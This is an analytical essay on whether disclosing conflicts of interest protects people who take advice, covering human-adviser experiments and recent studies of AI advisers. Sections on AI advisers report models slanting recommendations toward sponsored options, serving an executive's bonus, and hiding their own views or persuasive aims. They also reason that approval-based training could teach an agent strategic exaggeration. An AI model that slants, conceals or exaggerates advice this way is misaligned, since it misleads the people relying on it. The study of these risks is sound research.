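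Approvers who work with AI are often in the same position as the patients Cain and Banker describe, because many of their decisions have no right answer that could later reveal biased advice. When nobody can detect the bias, nobody can penalise the agent or its vendor for it.

### When the adviser is an AI

An AI adviser may have a conflict of interest because its vendor profits if the manager follows the advice, or because its training rewarded it for having its recommendations accepted. Whether disclosing such a conflict would make the advice worse depends on which mechanism is at work.

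Moral licensing presupposes something like guilt. Human advisers hold back because they would feel bad about misleading someone, and disclosure relieves that feeling. There is no good reason to assume that a language model works this way. A model might have learned from human writing to hold back less after disclosing, but that would need separate evidence.

Strategic exaggeration requires only that an adviser be rewarded when its advice is followed, and training on human approval could supply that reward. Suppose a vendor keeps retraining its agent on the decisions of thousands of managers, rewarding the recommendations they accept. The vendor then adds a notice about the agent's bias, and managers start to reject more recommendations. Managers still accept those with fewer caveats or larger projected savings, so the training reinforces those features. Eventually the agent exaggerates roughly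 enough to offset the managers' caution, even though nobody intended this and the agent need not understand what the notice is for.

The predicted risk arises when the vendor retrains the model on decisions that managers made with the notice on screen, or when the model's instructions mention the notice. Adding a notice to the approval screen cannot change the advice of a model that has finished training and has no information about the notice.

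Recent experiments show that language models give slanted advice when they have a conflict of interest. In *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), twelve models given a mild instruction to promote a sponsored option recommended it 17% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. The paper also compared ten of the models' recommendations with and without a user's request for a comparison table. In 465 of 1,000 paired trials, the models recommended the sponsored option only without the request, and in 6 only with it. A user can therefore sometimes undo a slant with a simple request, at least when the slant comes from an instruction and the options are easy to compare.

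Models may mention a conflict of interest without treating it as something to correct for. In *Loyalty Capture* (2026), models made business recommendations that could affect an executive's bonus. One model worked out that ending a research programme would save $75,000 and push operating income just past the target for the chief executive's $250,000 bonus. Models could openly cite the bonus as a business reason for their recommendation. A manager who read this would receive an accurate disclosure, but the advice would still serve the executive.

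Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) found in *Advising or Convincing?* that AI models usually don't mention their own position when they criticise a user's view. They made six models choose sides on 220 contested questions, such as whether to cancel student debt, then asked for help with the same questions on behalf of a user who already leaned one way. The models gave one-sided criticism of the user's view in 46% of replies when that view conflicted with the side they had chosen, and in 16% when it matched. Of the replies that criticised the user's view, 85% did not mention that the model had a view of its own.

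When the models did disclose a view, they also pushed harder for it on average. This resembles the coin-jar result but is weaker evidence, because Pradhan and colleagues did not assign disclosure at random. A model may be more likely to mention a view when the view is strong, in which case that strength would explain both the disclosure and the push. The models also had nothing to gain from persuading the user, so strategic exaggeration wouldn't be expected.

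The closest evidence on strategic exaggeration comes from *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026), which showed language models a number between 0 and 1 and told them they would score best if the recipient's guess landed a fixed amount above it. The models typically reported the true number plus exactly that amount, for example 0.62 when the number was 0.50 and the amount was 0.12. A strategic adviser who expected the recipient to subtract 0.12 would have said 0.74. Instructions to maximise the score or to be honest made almost no difference.

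This is mildly reassuring, because a recipient who knew the size of the bias could subtract it and recover the truth. But the researchers told the models about the payoff only in a prompt. A model trained for months with rewards for acceptance might behave differently. The recipient was also a statistical program that learned to correct for the models' tendencies, so exaggerating more would not have worked for long.

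None of these results compares the same model's advice with and without a disclosure to the recipient, so they do not test the prediction. A proper test would train two copies of a model on whether people accept its recommendations, show a notice to the people in only one group, and then compare the copies' advice on identical cases. If the copy trained with the notice overstated its recommendations more, that would be strategic exaggeration, or at least something with the same effect on the approver.

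### The people who deploy the AI

Moral licensing may affect the decisions of people at vendors and the organisations that buy from them, even if it doesn't affect the model. A product team that knows its agent favours cutting programmes might delay the release to fix the problem. If the approval screen already warns managers about it, the team may feel that it has done its part. The agency might stop checking the agent's recommendations for a pattern because its managers have been told about the bias. Cain and Banker suggest that replacing efforts to reduce a conflict with disclosure is perhaps the most consequential of disclosure's harmful effects. Neither they nor the experiments with AI advisers described above measure it.

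Disclosure could also make deployers more careful, as it did the advisers in Sah and Loewenstein's later experiments. They mention a possible real-world parallel in the District of Columbia, where drug companies' spending on marketing, including gifts to doctors, declined between 2007 and 2010 after the District made them disclose it. The decline could have had other causes, but it is plausible that disclosure gave the companies an incentive to spend less.

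The wording of the notice probably affects which way deployers respond. "AI recommendations may be biased" applies to every vendor, so it embarrasses none of them. If the vendor has to write "We sell the service that would replace this programme", it has a reason to let another company supply the agent, and the agency has a reason to ask for that. If another company does supply the agent, the notice will have improved the advice before any manager reads it.

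## What disclosing a conflict of interest does to the person advised

If an adviser still has a conflict of interest, disclosing it can protect the person advised only if that person is willing to reject the advice. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) found in *The Burden of Disclosure* that disclosure can make people less willing to do so. In their experiments, people who learned that the adviser stood to gain trusted the advice less but followed it more often.

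### A choice between two dice

Sah and her co-authors recruited members of the public in Pittsburgh and paired strangers, one as adviser and the other as chooser. The chooser would roll one of two dice and win the prize that matched the number. Die A's prizes included a $20 Amazon voucher, while nothing on die B was worth more than $5. In a pre-test, 98% of people preferred die A, and they valued it at about $30 on average, compared with $11 for die B. The adviser wrote a recommendation on a form that listed all the prizes, so the chooser knew as much about the dice as the adviser did. The adviser then handed over the form and watched the chooser circle A or B.

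Advisers without a conflict earned a die roll whichever die the chooser took. Of these advisers, 93% recommended die A, and 93% of their choosers took it. The other advisers earned a roll only if the chooser took die B, and most of them recommended it. When these advisers kept their interest hidden, 42% of choosers took die B, compared with 76% when the advisers had to write on the form that they would get a roll for B and nothing for A (p = 0.001).

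Advisers recommended die B slightly more often after disclosing, but this can't explain the effect, which remains among choosers whose advisers recommended die B. The table includes only those choosers for all six experiments.

| Experiment | What varied | Choosers who followed advice to take the worse die |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Conflict hidden, or adviser discloses | 53%, 81% |
| 2 (larger prizes) | Conflict hidden, or adviser discloses | 36%, 82% |
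| 3 | Adviser discloses, or a note from the experimenters does | 84%, 52% |
| 4 | Adviser discloses; note that the adviser knows about; note that the adviser doesn't know about | 92%, 72%, 47% |
| 5 (adviser watches) | Conflict hidden, or adviser discloses | 28%, 88% (50% after a chance to revise) |
| 5 (adviser has left) | Conflict hidden, or adviser discloses | 15%, 59% |
| 6 (adviser knows more) | Conflict hidden, or adviser discloses | 64%, 87% |

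The second experiment tested whether people gave in only because little was at stake. Its top prize was a $50 voucher, and the gap in value between the dice was about twice as large as before. Compared with the first experiment, fewer choosers followed bad advice when the adviser's conflict was hidden, but just as many did when it was disclosed. In the sixth experiment, each die had a mystery prize that only the adviser knew about, which gave choosers a sensible reason to listen, but disclosure still increased compliance. These stakes are small compared with those of a real medical or business decision, though, and people may find it easier to refuse when they have more to lose.

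### Disclosure as a request for a favour

Sah and her co-authors attribute the result to the "panhandler effect", named after an American word for a beggar. People who would cross the street to avoid a beggar often give when someone asks them directly. An adviser's statement "I gain if you choose B" is meant as a warning, but the chooser may hear it as a request to choose B. The chooser can't avoid that request, because the adviser is there waiting for an answer.

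The choosers filled in questionnaires away from the adviser, and their answers fit this explanation. Among those advised to take die B in the first experiment, disclosure reduced agreement that the adviser had put their interests first (from 3.35 to 2.86 on a five-point scale). It also increased their wish to help the adviser (from 3.03 to 3.44) and their discomfort at turning down the advice (from 2.57 to 3.14).

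But the choosers may have acted out of kindness. They learned only from the disclosure that the adviser would lose out if they took die A, and some people will happily give up a voucher so that a stranger gets something too. That wouldn't be a failure of judgment. Sah and colleagues reply that choosers were less pleased with their choice after a disclosure and liked the adviser slightly less.

The fifth experiment gives better evidence. Some choosers decided in front of the adviser, then could change their minds after the adviser left. After a disclosure, 43% of those who had taken the worse die switched, even though switching cost the adviser the same $5 voucher as refusing in person would have. None switched when the conflict was hidden. The people who switched seem to have taken the worse die because the adviser was there. Kindness may well explain why some of the others kept it with nobody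 watching.

### Insinuation anxiety

People may also follow advice because they fear offending the adviser. This fear is called insinuation anxiety when it comes from the sense that rejecting the advice would suggest the adviser is biased. A patient who turns down a clinical trial may just prefer a familiar drug, but once the doctor has mentioned a referral fee, the same refusal can look like an accusation. The patient may worry about this even if they don't care whether the doctor gets the fee.

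Which pressure matters more depends on what people expect of the adviser. People expect a used-car dealer to be self-interested, so a customer can refuse a car without insulting the dealer, but might take pity on one who needs the sale to keep a job. A customer buying from a friend has more reason to worry about the insult.

*The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023) reviews work on both pressures, including four experiments on insinuation anxiety that the same three researchers published in 2019. In three of these, participants imagined being patients and listened to a recording of a doctor's advice. In the first, which had 112 participants, those who heard the doctor mention a referral fee worried more that refusing would make the doctor feel accused of bias (3.13 versus 2.41 on a five-point scale) and trusted the doctor less (3.68 versus 4.02). Their stated likelihood of following the advice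 barely differed, perhaps because the two effects cancelled out.

Another experiment, with 785 people, also asked whether participants wanted to help the doctor by following the advice. Disclosure reduced this wish from 3.10 to 2.70 but increased insinuation anxiety, so the two pressures seem to be distinct. Telling participants that the law required the doctor to disclose made little difference to their reactions. In the third experiment, 485 university alumni heard from a doctor who needed more patients in a trial in order to publish its results. Their anxiety rose about equally whether the doctor described the need as modest or urgent. When the doctor said there was no personal interest, anxiety was lower than with no disclosure.

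In both of these larger experiments, however, disclosure made participants less likely to say they would follow the advice. Among the 785 participants, the average rating fell from 3.73 to 3.14. Supporters of disclosure hope for this effect, but it helps patients only if the advice was bad. Sah and Feiler (2020), in *The Disclosure Penalty and the Altruistic Signal*, studied the opposite problem, in which people discount good advice because it came with a disclosure.

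### The ferry experiment

In the fourth experiment, a man working for the researchers offered 253 ferry passengers travelling between Connecticut and Long Island $5 to fill in a short survey. Afterwards they could take the $5 or enter a lottery that paid between nothing and $10. He recommended the lottery to everyone except those in a no-advice group, and he first told one group that he would get a small bonus if they chose it. In a widely repeated result, 8% of passengers chose the lottery without advice, 20% with advice, and 42% when they also knew about the bonus.

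| What the man said | Passengers who chose the lottery |
|---|---|
| No recommendation | 5 of 61 (8%) |
| Recommended the lottery | 14 of 70 (20%) |
| Mentioned that the lottery carried some risk, then recommended it | 10 of 60 (17%) |
| Mentioned his bonus, then recommended it | 26 of 62 (42%) |

The group that heard about the risk shows that the extra conversation didn't cause the rise. The difference between 20% and 42% is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.006).

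The explanation is less certain than the result. Sah's Los Angeles Times opinion piece, *Why you find it so hard to resist taking bad advice*, says passengers felt uncomfortable rejecting the man's advice because doing so would insinuate that he was biased. But this insinuation anxiety rose only from 2.59 to 2.89 on a seven-point scale, which narrowly misses statistical significance (p = 0.072). The pressure to help him rose by a similar amount, which could easily be chance (p = 0.18).

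The effect came almost entirely from women. The share of women choosing the lottery rose from 15% to 47% when the man disclosed his bonus, while the share of men was 32% without the disclosure and 29% with it. Only women reported significantly more of both pressures after the disclosure. The researchers hadn't predicted this difference, and one man gave all the advice, so it may not hold for other advisers.

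Giving in also cost passengers little. The lottery paid $4.72 on average, so a passenger who chose it gave up 28 cents and earned the man 50 cents. Passengers didn't know these figures, but many may have guessed that they had little to lose.

It isn't clear why disclosure increased compliance on the ferry but not in the recorded consultations. Sah and her co-authors think people who only imagine refusing advice underestimate how uncomfortable it will be. That is plausible, and a reason not to rely on a survey that asks approvers how they would react to a disclosure. But the stakes could also explain some of the difference, since the ferry passengers were choosing between small sums of money, while the participants imagining themselves as patients were thinking about their health.

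### What reduced the pressure

The pressure fell when someone other than the adviser made the disclosure. In the third dice experiment, 84% of choosers followed bad advice when the adviser told them about the conflict, compared with 52% when they learned about it from a note in the experimenters' instructions, although both groups trusted the advice about equally. In the medical experiment with 785 people, participants were less likely to say they would follow the doctor's advice when they heard about the doctor's interest from the clinic's management than when they heard about it from the doctor (2.89 versus 3.14).

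Choosers were also less likely to follow bad advice when they were told that the adviser didn't know about the disclosure. In the fourth dice experiment, the experimenters gave two groups of choosers a note about whether the adviser knew they had been told. Of those who read that the adviser knew, 72% followed the bad advice, compared with 47% of those who read that the adviser did not (p = 0.03). Choosers in the second group could turn down the advice without seeming to turn down a request.

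Letting people decide in private also reduced compliance. In the fifth experiment, 88% of choosers followed bad advice in front of an adviser who had disclosed a conflict, and 59% did so after that adviser had left. Only 15% did so in private when the conflict was hidden, so disclosure still did a lot of harm. The privacy was incomplete, because advisers would later learn what the chooser had picked from whether they themselves received a voucher.

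A chance to reconsider reduced compliance from 88% to 50%, still higher than the 28% in the matching group with an undisclosed conflict. The gap between 50% and 28% could be chance (p = 0.11), but the comparison included only 49 choosers, so the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the pressure was gone.

None of the dice experiments showed that disclosing the conflict made people less likely to take bad advice than hiding it. The third experiment had no hidden-conflict group, but its 52% is close to the 53% for a hidden conflict in the first. Better ways of disclosing seem only to have removed some of the harm that disclosure had caused.

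Sah describes a trial at the Cleveland Clinic, an American hospital group, that applied some of these lessons to just over 1,900 patients. Before appointments, the hospital sent disclosure letters to some patients whose doctors had financial ties to industry worth $20,000 or more. The letters did inform people, with 57% aware of their doctor's conflict, but they did not significantly change patients' trust or the rate of missed or cancelled appointments. Of those who remembered the letter, only 6% said it had affected their opinion of the doctor.

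The trial didn't measure whether patients took biased advice. Still, Sah plausibly suggests that the response was weak because people who are ill don't want to look for another doctor. An approver may be similarly reluctant to reject the AI's recommendation if that means redoing the analysis by hand before a deadline.

### When disclosure raises trust

Disclosure doesn't always reduce trust. In *Effect of physician disclosure of specialty bias on patient trust*, Sah, Fagerlin and Ubel (2016) studied surgeons who told men with early prostate cancer that surgeons tend to favour surgery. The University of Utah's *When doctors admit bias patients are more likely trust them* (2016) reports that 71% of the 35 patients whose surgeons admitted this bias chose surgery, compared with 25% of the other 184. The two groups had not differed significantly in their preference for surgery beforehand.

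Surgeons who admitted the bias also recommended surgery more forcefully, so we can't tell from the consultations whether the admission itself affected patients' choices. The researchers ran an experiment in which 447 men watched an actor play the surgeon. Of those who saw the disclosure, 74% chose surgery over radiation, compared with 64% of those who didn't. The men who saw it were also more likely to call the surgeon biased (66% compared with 40%), yet they had more confidence in the surgeon's expertise.

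The wording may partly explain this. Sah quotes the line from the video: "Remember, I'm a surgeon so I know more about surgery than radiation." The surgeon is both admitting a bias and claiming expertise, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. In practice they often occur together, since a specialist's bias usually comes from the same training as their knowledge.

People can interpret even a paid endorsement as a sign of expertise. Sah, Malaviya and Thompson (2018), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue*, found that readers trusted a blogger's expertise more when the blogger disclosed a conflict. One of the posts, described in Sah's review, was about decorating small flats and included praise for a property website. Young adults were more likely to say they would share the post and take its advice when it included a statement in bold that the website had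 paid for the review. Fewer than half of them could later recall the statement.

In another experiment, seeing a disclosure made readers more persuaded. Having to write down their thoughts about it mostly removed that increase, but often left them no less persuaded than readers who saw no disclosure. A notice that "this agent was trained on ten thousand programme closures" might also make the agent more persuasive. It would explain to the manager of the job-training programme why the agent might favour closing programmes, but the manager could take it as a reason to defer.

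### Whether the pressure carries over to AI

In the dice and ferry experiments, the adviser was a person who stood to gain, could usually see the decision and might have taken offence. An AI agent has no bonus to lose, and few people worry about hurting its feelings, so there is little reason to expect the same effect.

The nearest test is in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026). Frequent readers of e-books chose a book to keep after talking with a chatbot instructed to promote a randomly selected fifth of the catalogue. Without any disclosure, 61.2% chose a promoted book. With a warning beforehand and a "Sponsored" label beside each promoted book, 55.5% did, a difference that could be due to chance. On a normal approximation, the figures are compatible with anything from a fall of about 12 percentage points to a rise of about 1, so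 a doubling of compliance like the one on the ferry is very unlikely in this setting.

The test is imperfect because many participants could not identify the promoted books even with the labels, and people won't feel pressure from a disclosure they haven't taken in. The participants also weren't told of a particular person who would earn money from their choice. But other chatbot experiments support the same conclusion. The fuller notice that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested, which revealed the chatbot's instructions, roughly halved the chatbot's influence, and 79.1% of participants remembered seeing the notice. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) recruited 2,800 people to discuss a personal dispute with a chatbot that took their side. Warnings changed how people saw the chatbot but not how much it influenced them.

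AI can exert some social pressure without any disclosure, especially when several agents agree. In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (Song, Tan and colleagues, 2024), 93 people discussed self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five AI agents, all presenting the same arguments. The share who said they felt pressure to agree was 3% (one person) with one agent, 12% (four people) with three and 20% (six people) with five. These numbers are small, but questionnaire ratings showed a similar pattern.

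When the agents disagreed with a participant, a group of three changed the participant's opinion more than a single agent did, but a group of five did not, perhaps because some people resented being outnumbered. The agents had names and cartoon faces, and a host pointed out when they all agreed, which an ordinary approval screen wouldn't do.

People can also treat agreement among AI advisers as evidence. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) asked 348 people to predict strangers' incomes, reoffending and romantic interest, with advice from one or more AIs. People relied too much on panels that mostly agreed, and a single dissenting AI reduced the pressure to conform. Making the panel seem more human did not increase that pressure on average. Earlier research they review suggests that the wish to fit in is generally weaker with machines than with people.

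An approver probably feels very little social pressure from a single agent, but might feel more when a planning agent, a checking agent and a compliance agent all approve. The approver might also take their agreement as stronger evidence than it is.

### Colleagues and suppliers behind the AI

Rejecting an AI's advice can still offend a person. Suppose a colleague chose the agent for the job-training review, and the approval screen shows that the agent's vendor sells the service that would replace the programme. The manager could have rejected the recommendation to close the programme because the placement data look weak, but after this notice a rejection might suggest that the colleague bought a biased product or was too close to the vendor. The manager might then approve the closure to avoid an awkward conversation.

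This is an inference from the experiments with human advisers. Sah and her co-authors showed that people can feel such pressure when the adviser is a person who gains from the advice. The chatbot experiments described here had no colleague or supplier behind the AI, so they don't show whether people would feel the same pressure when there is one. The pressure could be weaker because the colleague isn't giving the advice, or stronger because the manager has to work with that colleague for years.

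A notice could also sound like a request for a favour if, for instance, it disclosed that the project team's bonus depends on how many of the agent's recommendations managers accept. The choosers in the dice experiments gave up their own prizes to satisfy such a request, whereas a manager would be giving up something that belongs to the trainees or the agency. A sense of duty might make managers more reluctant to do that, but they might also find it easier to be generous at someone else's expense.

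An approver may also say yes to avoid holding up a shared project. That pressure exists whether or not anyone discloses a conflict, and a notice would add to it only by drawing attention to the people a refusal would disappoint.

These pressures should be weaker on an ordinary approval screen, because the notice usually comes from the organisation or the vendor and the manager reads it alone. But colleagues often know the notice's exact contents, and the system may record the manager's decision where they can see it. This is similar to the fifth dice experiment, in which the adviser left the room but found out the answer later.

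All of this applies to notices that reveal someone's interest. A source label, such as "An AI agent prepared this summary", doesn't identify anyone who gains if the manager approves. It might make refusal easier, since people may find it less awkward to reject a machine's draft than a colleague's.

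## What happens when people are told that advice comes from an AI

Labeling advice as coming from an AI may make it less awkward to reject, but an approver also needs a reason to reject it. Researchers have tested notices that might provide a reason, from labels that name only the source to warnings that say which way the AI is biased. The labels have mostly made no measurable difference to how much people change their views. The warnings have lowered people's opinion of the AI more reliably than they have reduced its influence.

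### Labels that name only the source

People can find an argument just as convincing when they know an AI wrote it. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (2026), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues gave 1,601 Americans a message in favour of one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. An AI wrote all the messages, and the researchers corrected the factual errors. They told one group that the author was an expert AI model trained in US policy, another that it was a human policy expert, and a third nothing about the author.

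The messages moved people's views by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Adding the AI label changed this by only 0.11 points compared with no label. Allowing for chance, the label could have reduced the messages' effect by at most about two points, or a fifth. Readers moved 1.04 points less with the AI label than with the human one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The labels made no detectable difference to how accurate readers thought the message was or how willing they were to share it.

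Of the people who saw a label, 92.0% believed it. Of those who saw no label, only 31% thought an AI had written the message, so most people who saw the AI label learned something new from it. This makes the experiment a better test than Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's, in which a source label also had no effect but nearly everyone already knew they were talking to an AI.

However, the label "expert AI model" implies expertise as well as identifying the author as an AI, and a plain "written by AI" might have put readers off more. The experiment also dates from 2024, and the researchers deliberately chose policies on which few people have firm views.

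Source labels can make people either more sceptical of a text or more open to it. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports that the label made readers more sceptical even when a headline was true or written by a person, apparently because they assumed that an AI had done all the work. But Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* reports that people were more open to a political argument from the other side when they thought it came from an AI rather than a person. An approver who believes that an AI has no agenda might similarly become less critical of advice on seeing a source label.

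### General warnings about bias

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues compared a source label with two stronger warnings in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, the experiment in which a chatbot took people's side in personal disputes. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to flatter and agree with people. The 2,610 people in the final analysis saw either no banner or one of the three in the table, which stayed above the chat throughout.

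| Banner | Moral trust in the chatbot | Trust in its performance | Belief that one was in the right | Willingness to repair the dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "This chatbot is AI, not human." | No significant change | No significant change | −0.05 | +0.03 |
| "This chatbot is AI", followed by "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." | −0.18 | −0.11 | −0.08 | +0.06 |
| The same warning, plus a statement that this "has been shown to have negative impacts" on relationships and well-being | −0.16 | −0.11 | −0.09 | −0.01 |

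The figures are differences from the group that saw no banner, measured in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. They are all small. A fall of 0.18 would put the average participant at about the 43rd percentile of the no-banner group.

The four falls in trust are statistically significant, but the changes in the last two columns are not. People who saw either warning also considered the chatbot less objective and were less inclined to use it again. But they were about as sure that they had been in the right, and about as unwilling to apologise or make amends, as people who had seen no warning. They also felt just as understood by the chatbot.

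The gap between what people thought of the chatbot and how far it influenced them is less certain than the paper's title suggests. The strongest warning reduced trust in the chatbot's performance by 0.11 and people's belief that they were in the right by 0.09. These effects are almost the same size, although only the first is statistically significant. The true reduction in that belief could be as large as 0.20. The researchers had decided beforehand that 0.15 was the smallest effect worth caring about, so they can't rule out a useful benefit. The evidence is firmer on people's willingness to repair the dispute, which the strongest warning probably increased by no more than 0.09.

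Every participant talked to the sycophantic chatbot, so the experiment doesn't show how much the chatbot influenced them, which is the most a warning could have removed. Earlier studies, some by the same researchers, found that sycophantic chatbots made people less willing to repair a conflict than more balanced chatbots did.

Warnings also failed to protect people from a slanted writing assistant. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues in which people wrote a short essay while an AI suggested how to continue it. In the first, with 1,485 people, the suggestions favoured standardised tests in education. On a five-point scale, the writers' attitudes ended up nearly half a point closer to that view than those of people who wrote without help. Attitudes moved even among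 the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggestions. A plain list of the AI's arguments had less effect than the suggestions.

The second experiment, with 1,097 people, covered topics such as fracking and the death penalty. The researchers warned some participants about the assistant's bias before they started writing and told others immediately after they finished. Neither group's views shifted any less than those of people who received no warning. Most people who used the slanted assistant called it reasonable and balanced, and most denied that it had influenced them.

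These results matter to approvers who have to give written reasons. If the manager of the job-training programme justifies the decision in a form whose autocomplete suggestions favour closure, the manager's view could shift even if the manager types every word. Williams-Ceci wonders whether a warning would need to appear alongside the slanted suggestions. That may help, but the sycophancy banners were visible for the whole conversation and had little if any effect on people's judgment of their own behaviour.

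### Warnings that give the direction

A general warning leaves people to guess which way to adjust their views. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested warnings that indicate the direction. Each of the 2,144 US participants held a belief that mainstream economists regard as mistaken, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT, instructed to be persuasive but truthful, tried to talk them out of it in three rounds of conversation.

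Before the conversation, one group saw no warning. A second read that AI systems may be biased, without being told in which direction. A third read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the political party they opposed. The fourth read a similar warning that included facts about the political ties of Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and saw a photograph of him with a politician from that party.

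On a scale from 0 to 4, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points without a warning, by 0.93 after the shorter directional warning and by 0.86 after the longer one. The longer warning therefore reduced the AI's influence by

(1.20 − 0.86) ÷ 1.20 = 28%,

and the shorter one by 23%. Both directional warnings reduced it significantly more than the general warning did. The conversations show one way this happened: people who had read the longer warning wrote more and argued back more.

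A notice can make people resist an AI somewhat. But the AI kept nearly three-quarters of its influence even after the longer warning, and in this experiment that influence was mostly good for people. Among those who started with a strong mistaken belief, 34.4% of people who got no warning abandoned it completely, compared with 22.1% of those who got the longer one. If protecting judgment means bringing people closer to the truth, the warnings worked against that, because they gave people a reason to resist the AI without helping them tell whether it was right.

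The warnings also drew on party loyalty, which most approvals don't involve. Like the warnings, a notice that "this agent tends to favour discontinuing programmes" gives the direction of the agent's bias, but it doesn't align the agent with the manager's political opponents, so the manager may feel less urge to argue with the agent.

In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, even labelling each promoted book "Sponsored" made no significant difference to people's choices. The labels and the accompanying warning together did raise people's average accuracy at identifying the promoted books from 17.9% to 35.1%.

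After people had chosen a book, the researchers asked whether they would keep it or take a dollar instead. They then revealed which books were sponsored and asked again. The share of people who kept their book fell by about five percentage points, whether or not they had seen the labels. People who had already allowed for the sponsorship should have reacted less to this news, so few of those who saw the labels seem to have done so.

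### People who notice the influence and move anyway

People sometimes recognise an influence without being told about it. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai asked 240 US investors to rank three unnamed drug companies as long-term investments, discuss them with an AI that argued for a particular ranking, and then rank them again. The AI's ranking rotated through all six possible orders, regardless of who the participant was. For half the participants, the AI tied its arguments to their values and to circumstances such as their job, age or income.

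Participants noticed when the advice was tailored to them, rating its tailoring at 5.57 out of 7, compared with 3.39 when it wasn't tailored. Those who received tailored advice also felt more influenced. Even so, 59.2% of them changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% of the others, and on average they moved further towards the AI's order. They did not consider the AI more correct or more trustworthy than the others did.

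Participants also rated how likely they were to invest in each company. Oddly, these ratings shifted towards the AI's view by the same amount with or without tailoring. Perhaps the tailored arguments changed choices between companies that participants found about equally appealing, without making any of them look much better.

Nobody told these investors that the AI was using their details to persuade them. Telling them might have helped, because people can notice that advice is personal without recognising it as a persuasion technique. But the paper gives some reason to doubt this, citing earlier research in which tailored messages outperformed untailored ones even when people knew about the tailoring.

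### Teachers who checked a wrong mark

Most of these experiments concerned opinions and personal choices. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) studied a task closer to professional approval. In the experiment, 1,339 Greek teachers saw a piece of student work with a clearly wrong mark. Some were told that a colleague had given the mark, and others that an AI grader had. They then entered the mark they thought the work deserved.

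The proposed mark was always 5 out of 10. In the harsh condition, four of the student's five answers were correct, so the fair mark was 8. In the lenient condition, only one was correct, so the fair mark was 2. A list showed the teachers which answers were right, so they could work out the fair mark by counting. The researchers measured how far each teacher's mark was from the fair mark.

| Condition | Average distance from the fair mark, "colleague" label | Average distance, "AI" label | Adjusted difference |
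|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.386 | 1.586 | +0.302 (p < 0.01) |
| Lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.942 | 1.818 | −0.120 (not significant) |

The adjusted difference accounts for the teachers' subject, region and experience, among other things. The paper uses it for its headline result, that harsh marks left a 22% larger error when the label named an AI (0.302 ÷ 1.386). The raw averages differ by only 0.200, or about 14%. Both calculations show a larger error with the AI label, but 22% is the less cautious figure.

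The teachers corrected the AI's harsh marks less than the colleague's, even though they rated the AI well below the colleague on qualities such as ability and fairness. The gaps in these ratings reached about two points on a scale from −5 to +5 and were largest in the lenient condition. *Annie, Are You Okay?* cites a study of radiologists with a similar result. The radiologists thought less of identical advice when it had an AI label, but the label changed neither how much they relied on the advice nor how accurate they were.

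Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers saw harshness as a sign of competence in an AI. But teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's in the harsh condition too, which doesn't fit that explanation well. The teachers also gave these ratings after choosing a mark, so the choice may have affected the ratings rather than the reverse. The extra deference was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology, although the differences between groups are uncertain. An organisation might well pick people like these to review an AI's work.

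The experiment had no group that saw the mark without a label. It therefore shows the effect of believing that an AI, rather than a colleague, did the work, but not the effect of adding a label to work of unknown origin.

The label also mattered much less than the wrong mark itself. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would have been 3 points off. Even with the list of correct answers in front of them, teachers were off by 1.4 to 1.9 points on average, whichever label they saw. Some may have been deliberately generous to a weak student, which could explain part of the error in the lenient condition, but not why so many gave too little credit to a student who had earned an 8. At best, removing the AI label would have reduced these teachers' error to what it was with a colleague's mark.

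### Why open persuasion can beat hidden persuasion

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, found that an AI that argued openly changed people's views much more than one that hid its aim. This is the opposite of what we would expect if people resist persuasion when they recognise it. They built a general-purpose chatbot and had 3,160 people use it for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot for the same period and then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

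The eight weeks of hidden argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. In terms of votes on a monthly payment of $1,500, these effects are about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

It would be a mistake to conclude that openness made the argument stronger, or that disclosure backfired. The two groups differed in much more than whether the chatbot hid its aim:

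- **Amount of argument.** The hidden argument came up in only about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten participants never encountered it. When it did come up, the sentences about basic income came to a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation.
- **Attention.** The chatbot slipped its hidden argument into conversations about something else, while the open conversation was about basic income from start to finish.
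- **Timing.** The researchers measured attitudes immediately after the open conversation, whereas many people had encountered the hidden argument days or weeks earlier.

Another part of the study suggests that attention matters a lot. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot instructed to present it favourably, and again hid this aim from them. Attitudes moved by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times the effect of the eight-week campaign. The two figures are only roughly comparable because the topic and questions were different.

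An AI that has to hide its aim also has to persuade less forcefully. When Salvi and colleagues told their shopping chatbot to conceal that it was promoting certain books, 40.7% of people chose one, compared with 61.2% when it could promote them freely. Neither group saw any labels. To isolate the effect of disclosure, an experiment would have to keep the conversation the same and tell only some people about the chatbot's aim.

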